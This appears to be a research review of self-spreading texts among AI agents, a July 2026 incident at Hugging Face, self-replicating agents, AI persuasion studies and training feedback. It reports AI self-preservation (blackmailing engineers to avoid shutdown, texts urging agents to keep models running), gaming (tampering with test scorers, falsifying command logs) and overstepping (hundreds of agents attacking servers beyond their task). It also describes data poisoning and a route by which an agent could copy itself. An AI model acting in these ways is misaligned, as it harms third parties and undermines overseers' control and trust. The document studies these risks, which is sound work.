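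The idea drifted because the agents blended it with their default instructions to be helpful. They also retold it in their own words, which tended to make it more acceptable to other agents. A demand to keep a particular model in service could easily get lost this way, while vaguer talk about continuity kept spreading. Texts with instructions to copy them word for word mostly did not drift.

The longest runs lasted 20 rounds, which gave selection some time to work. Two of the four action texts accumulated changes, while most changes to the other two died out. When the researchers tried the surviving versions on new agents, some spread better than the originals. Some of these successful versions had softer wording or an added list of the agents that had already passed the text on. Readers of Lopez and Douglas had doubted that seeds shared between people carry enough information for selection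 to act on. Text copied between agents does seem to carry enough, because versions differ in how well they spread and later copies inherit the difference. The researchers had wiped all the other files to make these changes easier to follow, but this also made the setting more artificial.

### Which agents resist

Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. No harmful ideology spread among Haiku agents in the chain. The researchers also tried to breed a text that would get agents to leak secrets. Several attempts failed completely on Haiku, but the approach had some success on Gemini 3 Flash.

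Stronger models usually resisted better. Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action texts. Even when the researchers put one in its standing instructions, the model refused to follow it, deleted it and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though it began to give way when its standing instructions were blank. Both models treated a request to spread a text as dangerous, even if the rest of the text was harmless.

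GPT-5.4 was an exception. It had rejected AI supremacy in the coding team, but it was about as susceptible to the action texts as Haiku, a weaker model. These texts presented each action as useful or routine, so a model that rejects an extreme ideology may still agree to the actions. A polite request to preserve another agent's notes would probably seem routine too.

Agents with blank standing instructions took up the texts most readily. Having a job to do gave some protection, mainly because carriers got distracted by their work and forgot to pass the text on. Agents put less trust in messages they believed came through a social network. Having a vivid character didn't protect agents, and one playing a pirate used pirate dialect to accept one of the action texts.

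### Warning agents in advance

The most effective safeguard was a short paragraph in the agent's standing instructions warning that some other agents had picked up self-spreading ideas, and that a request to do something and pass it on was a sign of one. The researchers used their first draft of the warning. With it in place, the action texts stopped spreading. In many cases the warned agent persuaded the carrier to drop the idea and rewrite its own instructions.

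The researchers then tried to evolve texts that could spread despite the warning. After 15 generations and more than 150 texts, none had spread beyond the first agent, and most had failed to convince even that agent. A few agents performed the action but refused to pass the request on. This harder test used only Haiku 4.5, so it is weaker evidence about more susceptible models such as Gemini 3 Flash.

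The warning works well because every successful text in these experiments had to contain an explicit and prominent instruction to spread it, which is what the warning describes. The description would not fit a subtler idea that spread because it led agents to talk about it. The researchers could not rule out such an idea, or a text that first gets the model to ignore its instructions. Someone also has to add the warning, and a person who already believes that AI systems deserve protection may prefer to leave it out of their own agent's instructions.

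### Social networks of agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted wide attention from late January 2026 and had tens of thousands of agents at its peak. The Anthropic team built a local imitation of it to experiment safely. They first let six agents fill it with posts, and many of these were about consciousness, digital souls and continuity, even though no mind virus had prompted them.

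The researchers then planted a text in the newest post. Some texts persuaded an agent to change its files, but none survived a second round, even when the agents had blank standing instructions and the content was harmless. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and they had many other posts to read. When a persuaded agent wrote its own post, it usually diluted the text and convinced nobody. The researchers had some success only when they added a conventional computer virus, a program that overwrote an agent's standing instructions once the agent installed it. The text then got through one round about 60% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% on GPT-5.4, but it did not work on Haiku.

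They also searched 1.4 million posts from the real Moltbook, dated up to March 18, 2026. After removing a spam campaign and filtering the rest, they found about 2,000 posts, by about 400 accounts, that tried to start something like a mind virus. They then checked whether other accounts had copied these posts. In nearly every case, one account or a small group had written most of the posts, and the others stopped posting them when it did. Seven synchronised bots were behind the most prominent attempt. A few other agents did what the posts asked, but they found no sign that anyone copied the request from those agents.

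A mock religion called Crustafarianism came closest to spreading by itself. Other accounts briefly kept posting about it after its main promoter slowed down. But it had also become popular among people, so some agents may have posted about it because their owners were interested. The search relied on explicit phrases, such as requests to repost, so it could have missed ideas that spread without such phrases.

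### Why the texts talk about resonance

Many of the texts in these experiments resembled the writing of Spiral Personas. They mentioned resonance, echoes and mirrors, and appealed to the agent's memory and continuity. Texts in this style may have been selected because they spread better, or the model that wrote them may already have tended to write this way.

To find out, the researchers had Kimi K2.5 write new texts for the chain without any selection. They had chosen Kimi because Claude models refused to write mind viruses. Resonance appeared in 29% of the new texts and 22% of those that had done well under selection. Consciousness and persistence appeared in 96% and 99%, so selection had added almost nothing. The researchers' prompt accounted for part of the consciousness and persistence theme. When they removed hints such as the mention of memory wipes, that theme fell to 53%, while resonance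 fell only slightly, to 23%. Other models produced the same themes when asked to write such texts, with Llama 3.3 as the notable exception. Most models seem to associate self-spreading ideas with this style, and the researchers don't know why.

Style may still help an idea spread. When the researchers rewrote the ideological texts in plain language, most of them spread less well, especially the harmful ones. But some plain versions spread well, and one spread better than its original.

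The researchers also compared activations within two openly available models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 32B, to find a direction that separates the mystical texts from plain versions, much as Lu and colleagues had done for the Assistant Axis. The direction lay close to characters such as the oracle and, in Qwen, far from the assistant. Pushing the models along it made them much more likely to message another agent about something they cared about. The mystical texts may have contained stronger calls to share than the plain ones, though, and the direction could partly reflect that. Models write in this mystical style before any selection has taken place, so an agent's talk of resonance and persistence is poor evidence that selection has shaped what it is spreading.

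### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research reconstructed how the agents came to cooperate. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and meant each to work alone. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. While looking for ways to cheat, some of these agents found they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages.

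About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 joined the attack. They recognised that the attack was outside their task. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, says their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it.

Participation spread quickly among the agents, but that doesn't show that any of them changed another's goals. More than 50 agents were posting within hours of the first message. Once one agent had shown a way into Hugging Face's servers, participation among those active on the board rose from about 20% to over 90%. Agents stuck on the same problem would take up a useful discovery quickly anyway. About 95% of the agents ran on a single model, and many were already trying to cheat before they found the board.

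Other events point to a shared disposition. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on July 6, when it replaced the package store. Agents set up two new ones on July 8, and the agent that started the second didn't know about the first. OpenAI has also said its agents had been using such boards in training since May.

Methods clearly did spread between agents. One agent inspected another's inbox on the board and copied the arrangement, although at least two agents had earlier come up with inboxes independently. Some agents worked out how to falsify the record of the commands they ran, and others then adopted the technique, which appears in about 7% of the transcripts. A later group of agents found old messages on the board and adopted the earlier agents' practice of signing messages cryptographically. The text left on the board passed on this method much as a file did in the chain experiment.

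Some agents also persuaded others to put the group first. Recruiters looked for agents near the end of their budget and asked them to try experiments likely to make them fail their own task. They sometimes pressed them hard. A number agreed, and some broke their own runs while supplying useful information. Another agent considered such an experiment but backed out because it decided the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit to the others. Agents may also have taken these requests as instructions. As Wijk and colleagues report, one researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases.

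The incident is good evidence that agents can share methods and mobilise one another within hours, but much weaker evidence that a new goal can spread among them. A better test of whether goals spread would give access to the same board to agents with solvable tasks, or to agents running on an unrelated model. The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, to read the transcripts, so their counts are approximate.

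### Agents that copy themselves

An agent might also spread without convincing anyone. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. The program that runs the agent is free, and the model usually runs on a company's servers. A "personality self-replicator" would be an agent that copies these files to another computer and starts a second agent from them. It would not need to steal the model's weights, which are roughly a million times larger and guarded by some developers.

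Current models can probably set up a server, install the program and upload the files. Paying for the server and the model is harder, but some hosting is free, and an owner may have left a payment method that the agent can access. Agents could also earn money, ask for donations or run scams. If some copies escaped supervision, those that were better at copying themselves or harder to notice would become more common. The expected harm is closer to that of computer viruses than to that of an AI takeover, and would be mostly fraud, spam and wasted computing power.

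This is a forecast, and such agents would have weaknesses. A hosting company can close the server, the model's developer can refuse the agents' requests, and a payment company can cut off their money. They would be much harder to stop if they could switch to an openly available model and to hosting that no single company controls. Their files could outlast the retirement of the model they were written for.

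People could help at every step by providing a server, money or access to another model. They might do so for profit, out of ideology or because an agent had persuaded them. An agent that aimed to last would therefore still benefit from human supporters, even if it could do all the copying itself.

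## How persuasive current AI systems are

To recruit a supporter, an AI system would have to change what a person thinks or does. Researchers have tested whether AI systems can do either, in experiments with thousands of paid participants. The models argued for policies, charities or products that the researchers picked, and none argued for its own survival.

### How researchers measure persuasion

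In the usual experiment, people rate how far they agree with a statement, such as a proposed policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then talk to a persuader and rate it again. Some people would give a different answer the second time anyway, so a randomly chosen comparison group has a chat about a neutral topic instead. The two groups start out with about the same average rating, which gives a simple measure:

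effect = average rating after persuasion − average rating after a neutral chat

If the treatment and control groups both start at 50 and finish at 64 and 51, respectively, the effect is 13 points. That average could mean that everybody in the treatment group moved by 13 points, or that a quarter of them moved by 52 and the rest didn't move. A campaign to save a model would gain more from the second result, because a few committed people can do more than many who are slightly more sympathetic. Most of these studies report only averages.

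### AI against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding comparison of AI with human persuaders. It reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The figures here come from the current version, whose title and some of whose numbers differ slightly from those in the June preprint it replaces.

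In three of the experiments, people discussed one of ten UK policies by text, typically for 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. They instructed the AI models to persuade with facts and evidence and offered the best human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Who took part | Average effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 points |
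| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm | 6.9 points |
| Tournament winners | The best 87 of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 points |
| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after training | 9.7 points |
| AI | Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12.9 points |

The debaters chose the policies they expected to argue best and spent about eight paid hours researching them, but the AI still beat them by 4.6 points. When the researchers estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 people in the first two experiments, none was more persuasive than the AI. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

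The debaters who returned spent another eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could argue with it, read its instructions, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but any gain in persuasiveness was too small to rule out chance. Their deficit relative to the AI in the same experiment shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1.

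In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. More people gave after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser, and those who gave donated larger amounts.

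### Why the AI did better

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. The researchers therefore tested a version of the AI limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

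Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's lead came from the amount of information it could deliver. Under the limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. People's ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, fell by nearly twice as much as their ratings of how well it understood them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied.

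This evidence is strong but indirect. The limits made replies both shorter and slower, and a person who receives a long reply at once may also have less opportunity to think of objections. The experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the information in the reply.

If the explanation is right, persuasiveness should grow more slowly than the amount of text a model can produce. The relationship the researchers fitted uses the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Lifting the limits took the AI from 12 claims to 37 and added 4.2 points, which gives a rough figure for each doubling:

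4.2 ÷ log₂(37 ÷ 12) ≈ 2.6 points

A model that made 74 claims would then gain another 2.6 points, but only if people read them. Six replies of 294 words already total about 1,760 words, which would take a typical adult perhaps half of a 14-minute conversation to read. A more capable model might still be more persuasive by choosing its claims well, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Size, instructions and training

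An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), compared ways of making a model more persuasive by testing 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive. But this pattern was clear only among models that the researchers had prepared for conversation in the same way, and computing power made no reliable difference among models that companies had prepared by their own methods.

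The work developers do after a model's initial training mattered more than its size. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers took to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. Telling models to use facts and evidence also raised the average effect, from 8.3 points to 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the listener's views and background added less than half a point on average. That counts against the fear that a model could recruit people mainly by finding each person's weak spots, although the models had only a short profile of each person and no long history of private conversations.

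The researchers also trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the first model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the second picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for two openly available models. The smaller one rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

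AI systems were often less accurate when they were more persuasive. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims didn't seem to be what persuaded people. When another model was told to invent facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to reward a model directly for changing minds. In Cheng and You (2025), *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, a small Llama model practised defending claims to a second language model and earned a reward when the second model moved towards the claim. Training raised the average shift over three rounds from 0.21 to 0.38 points on a seven-point scale. It also made the Llama model more persuasive to two models it had not practised on, though only slightly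 for one of them.

This result is far from showing that a model has learned to persuade people. Before this training, the same small model moved one listener model by 0.21 points and another by 1.34, so the choice of listener mattered far more than the training. Forty-five people judged whether the listener's reactions were reasonable, but nobody tested the trained model's persuasiveness on humans. The study does show that a developer can run this kind of training cheaply, without recruiting human listeners.

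### From opinions to actions

AI systems can persuade people to sign petitions, which is closer to advocacy than a change of opinion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 people in the UK to consider real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

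Telling the AI to give information about the issue changed opinions most, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign, with an effect of 16.2 points. The most effective, at 23.7 points, let the AI choose among all the others, which included making a concrete plan to act and leading the person from shared values to an explicit pledge. The researchers found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing, either across 15 combinations of model and instructions or across the eight strategies. With so few groups, they could have missed a moderate correlation, but the study still gives good reason not to predict an AI's effect on actions from its effect on opinions.

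Opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the increase in signing came mostly from people who already supported it. An AI system might therefore recruit more advocates by appealing to people who already believe that AI systems deserve protection than by trying to convert sceptics. Many such people use the forums that Lopez described.

All these actions were small. Signing took about a minute, and donors gave away money the researchers had just given them. Someone who campaigns against a model's retirement may have to write to strangers, put up with ridicule and keep going for weeks. The participants were also paid about £12 an hour, and without pay many would presumably have ignored a stranger's political message or closed the window. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that getting people's attention is a bigger obstacle than finding the right technique.

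Finding an audience may be less of an obstacle for a chatbot that people already use, since hundreds of millions of people talk to one every week. But they usually come for help with something else, and an unrequested appeal could annoy them. The policy experiments can't show how these users would respond.

### How long the effects last

In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. The 2026 comparison with expert humans surveyed 2,782 participants from its policy experiments again in September 2026, between 5 and 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders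 had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

One conversation therefore seems unlikely to produce a lasting advocate. Still, the small effect that remained months later suggests that some people really changed their minds, since they were unlikely to still be trying to please the researchers. However, the follow-up was not preregistered, and many of the original participants did not return.

A regular chatbot user may have another conversation within a day, long before the effect of the last one has faded. Repeated conversations might maintain or strengthen the effect, but they might also bore people or teach them to recognise attempts at persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as an open question. It is probably the most important one for recruitment, because the users Lopez described had been talking to their personas for months.

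### People who know that the AI has a stake

Telling people that they are talking to an AI makes little difference. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 people in the UK discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued on behalf of a campaign. With no label, their support rose by 12.6 points. With a prominent label saying that AI had generated the content, it rose by 13.1. Nearly everyone without a label had realised that it was a chatbot anyway. (These figures are simple before-and-after changes without a neutral chat for comparison, and the researchers chose policies on which people had proved easy to persuade.)

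A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, which gave the position it would argue for, the method it would use, and the order to hide its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They argued back more, found the chatbot more manipulative, and favoured harsher penalties for the campaign, but they did not become noticeably angrier. They saw all three parts of the instructions together, so the order to hide the goal may have caused much of the effect.

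*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a study in which 2,012 frequent ebook readers chose a book to receive afterwards. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Among people who used a search engine that put these books near the top, 22.4% picked one, compared with 61.2% of people who talked to a chatbot instructed to promote them. When the chatbot came with a warning and visible "Sponsored" labels, the figure was 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its promotion, the figure fell to 40.7%, but very few people could tell which books it had been promoting.

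The two results may differ because people looking for something to read have less reason to resist a suggestion than people with a view on taxes or immigration. Alternatively, the instruction to hide the goal may have put people off more than any label could. Neither experiment can show which explanation is right.

In both studies the stake belonged to a campaign or a seller. A chatbot that begs not to be switched off makes its own stake obvious. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research in which disclosure added little when people could already see that someone was trying to persuade them. Listeners might discount the plea because the chatbot's stake is obvious, or they might find it more moving for that reason, as they would if a person were begging for their life. The stake would be harder to notice if the chatbot argued for a general policy, such as a longer notice period before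 companies retire models. No one has compared the two kinds of appeal.

### When someone argues back

In all these experiments, a person talked to one persuader, and no opponent got to reply. In a dispute about retiring a model, however, the developer would give its reasons, journalists and other users would comment, and anyone unsure could ask a rival company's chatbot.

If two equally persuasive systems took opposite sides, their effects might largely cancel out, but only if people heard both. Someone who relies on one chatbot for company and advice may never ask another. The effects might also not cancel out if one side's position is easier to support with many specific claims.

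Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when everyone can use the same AI systems, power may go to the companies that build them, because those companies decide which positions their models will argue for. This gives a developer an unusual advantage in a dispute over retiring a model. The company that wants to retire the model is often the one running it, so it can instruct or train the model not to argue about the decision. It can't do this with a rival's chatbot or with an openly available model that someone else runs.

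### Could persuasion go far beyond human level?

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would become capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman in general intelligence. This has happened in a narrow sense, since AI is more persuasive than expert humans in short text conversations with strangers. Mass recruitment would require a system that could talk large numbers of people into sacrifices they would otherwise refuse to make.

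Several findings suggest that AI systems could become more persuasive. The models that beat the debaters were given only a short set of instructions, with no special training for the contest beyond whatever their developers had done. The 2025 study estimated that its best combination of model, instructions and training would have an effect of 15.9 points, and 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Reinforcement learning on real conversations could increase persuasiveness more than choosing among candidate replies does. An AI system can also talk to millions of people at once, so it could assemble more advocates than any human speaker even if it converted only a tiny share of them.

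But the measured lead over humans is modest. The AI's effect of 12.9 points was about one and a half times that of the elite debaters, and when the AI had to match their speed and length, it was about as persuasive as they were. Progress over time also looks slow. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points in the 2025 study, and the models compared with debaters, most of them newer, reached about 12.9, although all of them used the most effective instructions. The comparison is rough because the studies used different issues and participants, but it gives no sign that persuasiveness has improved as fast as AI's coding or mathematical ability.

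There may also be limits in the listener. Bayesian persuasion, the theory that Cheng and You used to design their training task, describes a persuader who chooses what evidence a rational listener will see. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a petition would do good, and will sign if the chance is at least 50%. The persuader arranges a test that always gives a favourable result if the petition would do good and does so three times in seven if it would not. The listener knows how the test works. A favourable result then comes up 60% of the time, and each time it raises the listener's estimate to exactly 50%:

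chance of a favourable result = 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

chance that the petition would do good, given that result = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5

The listener therefore signs 60% of the time, although the petition would do good only 30% of the time. The persuader can achieve this without lying. No persuader can do better than 60% with this listener, because the listener's estimates must average 30% across all possible results. Real people seldom know how a persuader has selected its evidence, so this limit doesn't protect them. That suggests why showing people a chatbot's instructions might protect them better than telling them that it is a chatbot.

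Human psychology may cap persuasion at a lower level, but nobody has measured such a cap. The effects fade after a conversation, which suggests that people's friends, habits and interests draw them back to their earlier views. The human persuaders in the experiments were all strangers to their listeners, so an AI that is more persuasive than a stranger may still be less persuasive than a spouse or close friend.

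Based on the evidence, AI is likely to be better than nearly all humans at short written persuasion, and to improve further if developers or others train it to persuade. The evidence doesn't suggest that a system will be able to control what most people do. The main uncertainty is how months of conversation could affect the small minority who are most open to the message.

### How developers treat the risk

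OpenAI used to track persuasion as one of the main dangers from its models, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. It did so under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's 2023 rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models. It later rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) does not include persuasion among the three areas it tracks or the research categories that the company announced for less developed threats. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. A model could therefore become much more persuasive without reaching any of that version's thresholds.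 Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a level of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the category covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still called this level exploratory. By then it was running experiments with human participants to measure how often models try to manipulate people and how well those attempts work.

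Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 17, 2026) keeps the level for harmful manipulation but places it under misuse, with cyberattacks and weapons. A separate part on misalignment, which covers models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, has levels for stealth, awareness of the model's own situation, and AI research. A model that recruited people to prevent its own retirement would not clearly belong in either part. Tests for harmful manipulation could still reveal that it had the necessary skill, regardless of who was directing it.

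## How training could turn accidental spread into a learned habit

A persuasive model won't necessarily use that skill to keep itself running. It would also need a tendency to do so across many conversations without users asking. Training could produce this tendency even if no AI system planned it. Text about earlier personas could enter the next model's training data, rewards based on user approval could favour replies that make people attached, and developers could keep or imitate models that users try to save from shutdown.

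### Text that reaches the next model

Developers train a chatbot model in two main stages. Pretraining uses a vast amount of text, and post-training uses example conversations and rewards to turn the model into an assistant. During pretraining, a new model can learn from the manifestos and seeds that dyads posted, as well as from news stories and essays about the users who saved a model.

Future models will probably learn that GPT-4o's tactic worked, as Lopez predicts in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. But they could learn this without becoming inclined to use the tactic, just as a model can learn how bank robbers work without becoming inclined to rob banks. A model with that inclination would start urging users to protest, unprompted, when it learned of its own retirement.

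Pretraining text might still create a disposition, because it also teaches a model how characters of a given kind tend to behave. If the AI characters in that text usually beg for their lives, the model may predict that an AI assistant would too, and write the assistant's replies accordingly.

This process is slow. Anthropic published a study of blackmail by AI models in June 2025 and released Claude Haiku 4.5 that October. But *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's pretraining had ended before the study came out. A text published four months before a model's release can therefore be too late for its pretraining. GPT-4o came out about eight months before the first cases that Lopez found, so training on posts about Spiralism can hardly have started the first wave.

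### How few documents are enough

A small number of documents can teach a model a narrow behaviour. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others. The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, adding documents that contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase. With 100, the attack failed. Its success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the training text. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text.

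The 115 users in Lopez's record would have passed 250 posts if each had written three. But the experiment trained a model to respond to one phrase with one kind of output, and the closest parallel among the things dyads post is a seed. If many posts pair the same symbols with mystical prose, a later model might write such prose whenever a user types the symbols, which would make old seeds work more often.

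A habit of recruiting people would be much more complicated than this reflex, since the model would have to recognise many different situations where it applies. Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviours need more documents. They also didn't test whether the reflex survives realistic post-training. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, but the effect weakened as training continued on clean text.

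### Whether text about bad AI makes AI worse

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested a broader disposition. The researchers trained four versions of a fairly small model, changing only the text about AI. One version trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used keyword lists to remove most discussion of AI, which took out about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a tempting choice. The AI chooses badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

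The researchers then asked each version 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. One answer was misaligned, meaning it would help an AI pursue its own aims, for example by gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The invented documents covered the scenarios in only one of the two sets of questions. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned answer before post-training.

| Training text | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
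| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus bad examples | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus good examples | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary discussion of AI seems to have made the model worse, since removing it from the training text lowered the misaligned share by 14 to 18 percentage points. But adding roughly seven million documents about badly behaved AI raised that share by only 6 points on the scenarios they covered and not at all on the others. That is a weak effect for so many documents, and posts by real dyads would make up far less of the training text.

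Post-training narrowed the gaps but didn't close them. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained with good examples chose the misaligned answer 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text. The version trained with bad examples also ended up better aligned than the ordinary one, perhaps because post-training can more easily correct a behaviour that the model already represents clearly.

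This result is less reassuring when the invented text comes late in training. In models tested before post-training, adding a tenth as much text near the end had a larger effect than spreading the full amount throughout. Some versions trained on bad examples late in training also stayed worse after post-training. Developers who add recent web text at the end to bring a model up to date might therefore give recent posts disproportionate influence.

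The questions measured what a small model predicts an AI assistant would choose, and the model was too weak for realistic tests of its own behaviour. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a test on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. The researchers gave each version of the model 230,000 of the same documents, either good or bad, and then trained it to reason about mathematics and code. On the original questions, the versions differed in the expected direction, but by less than before. In more realistic conversations and in tasks with tools, they mostly behaved similarly.

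In the conversations, training on either kind of document generally worked as well as training on neither, or better. OpenAI suggests that training on any text about alignment may have mattered more than how the AI in the text behaved. The researchers left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so their model differed from those companies release. They also warn that they may have used too little text.

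Anthropic's results give more support to the idea that such text matters. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude 4 models had blackmailed engineers to avoid shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the models' safety training, mostly chat, had not prepared them for tasks where they could act, so they fell back on what pretraining had taught them to expect of AI, probably from science fiction. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about AIs that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, similar improvements lasted through reinforcement learning.

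Anthropic publicly gave a simpler explanation, quoted in The Next Web (2026), that the behaviour came from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. The experiments support only part of that. Good stories reduced the blackmail, but they could have done so whatever its cause. The filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues is better evidence that existing text does harm, though it also removed neutral and friendly discussion of AI. The two companies' findings also conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI found a difference between good and bad documents in only two conversation tests. One of these was the blackmail test, where the good documents did better.

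In another of Anthropic's tests, which gave the model a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Its safety training seems to be tied partly to the Claude character. A Spiral Persona, with its own name and history, is further from that character, so the model may rely more on what it has read about other AI characters. The model might then plead for survival as that persona even if it calmly accepts retirement as the ordinary assistant.

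None of these studies tested that possibility. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one with the accounts of GPT-4o's return and one without them. Researchers would then tell both copies, during long conversations with an emotionally attached user, that they would soon be retired. If only the first copy asked the user for help, it would have learned to do so from the accounts.

### When user approval becomes a reward

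Rewards can change a model's behaviour much faster. In reinforcement learning, a scoring system rates the model's replies, and training makes replies like the higher-rated ones more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this process went wrong in an update to GPT-4o that reached all users by April 25, 2025. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28, which Lopez gives as its release date.

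The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. A simple formula shows how that can happen:

score = w × main rating + (1 − w) × user approval

Here w is the weight that the developer gives to the main rating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid reply gets 0.8 on the main rating and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9. If w is 0.9, the candid reply scores higher, at 0.77 to 0.54. If w is 0.5, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.65. The flattering reply comes out ahead once approval makes up more than about 43% of the score, so a developer can end up rewarding flattery without intending to.

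OpenAI describes each update as new post-training on top of a pretrained model, so a flattering habit does not necessarily carry over in the weights. It can return through example replies, some of which existing models write, and through the recorded ratings, if the developer uses them to train the next version. GPT-4o had five major updates in about a year, so a generation of a habit passed on this way lasts between two and three months.

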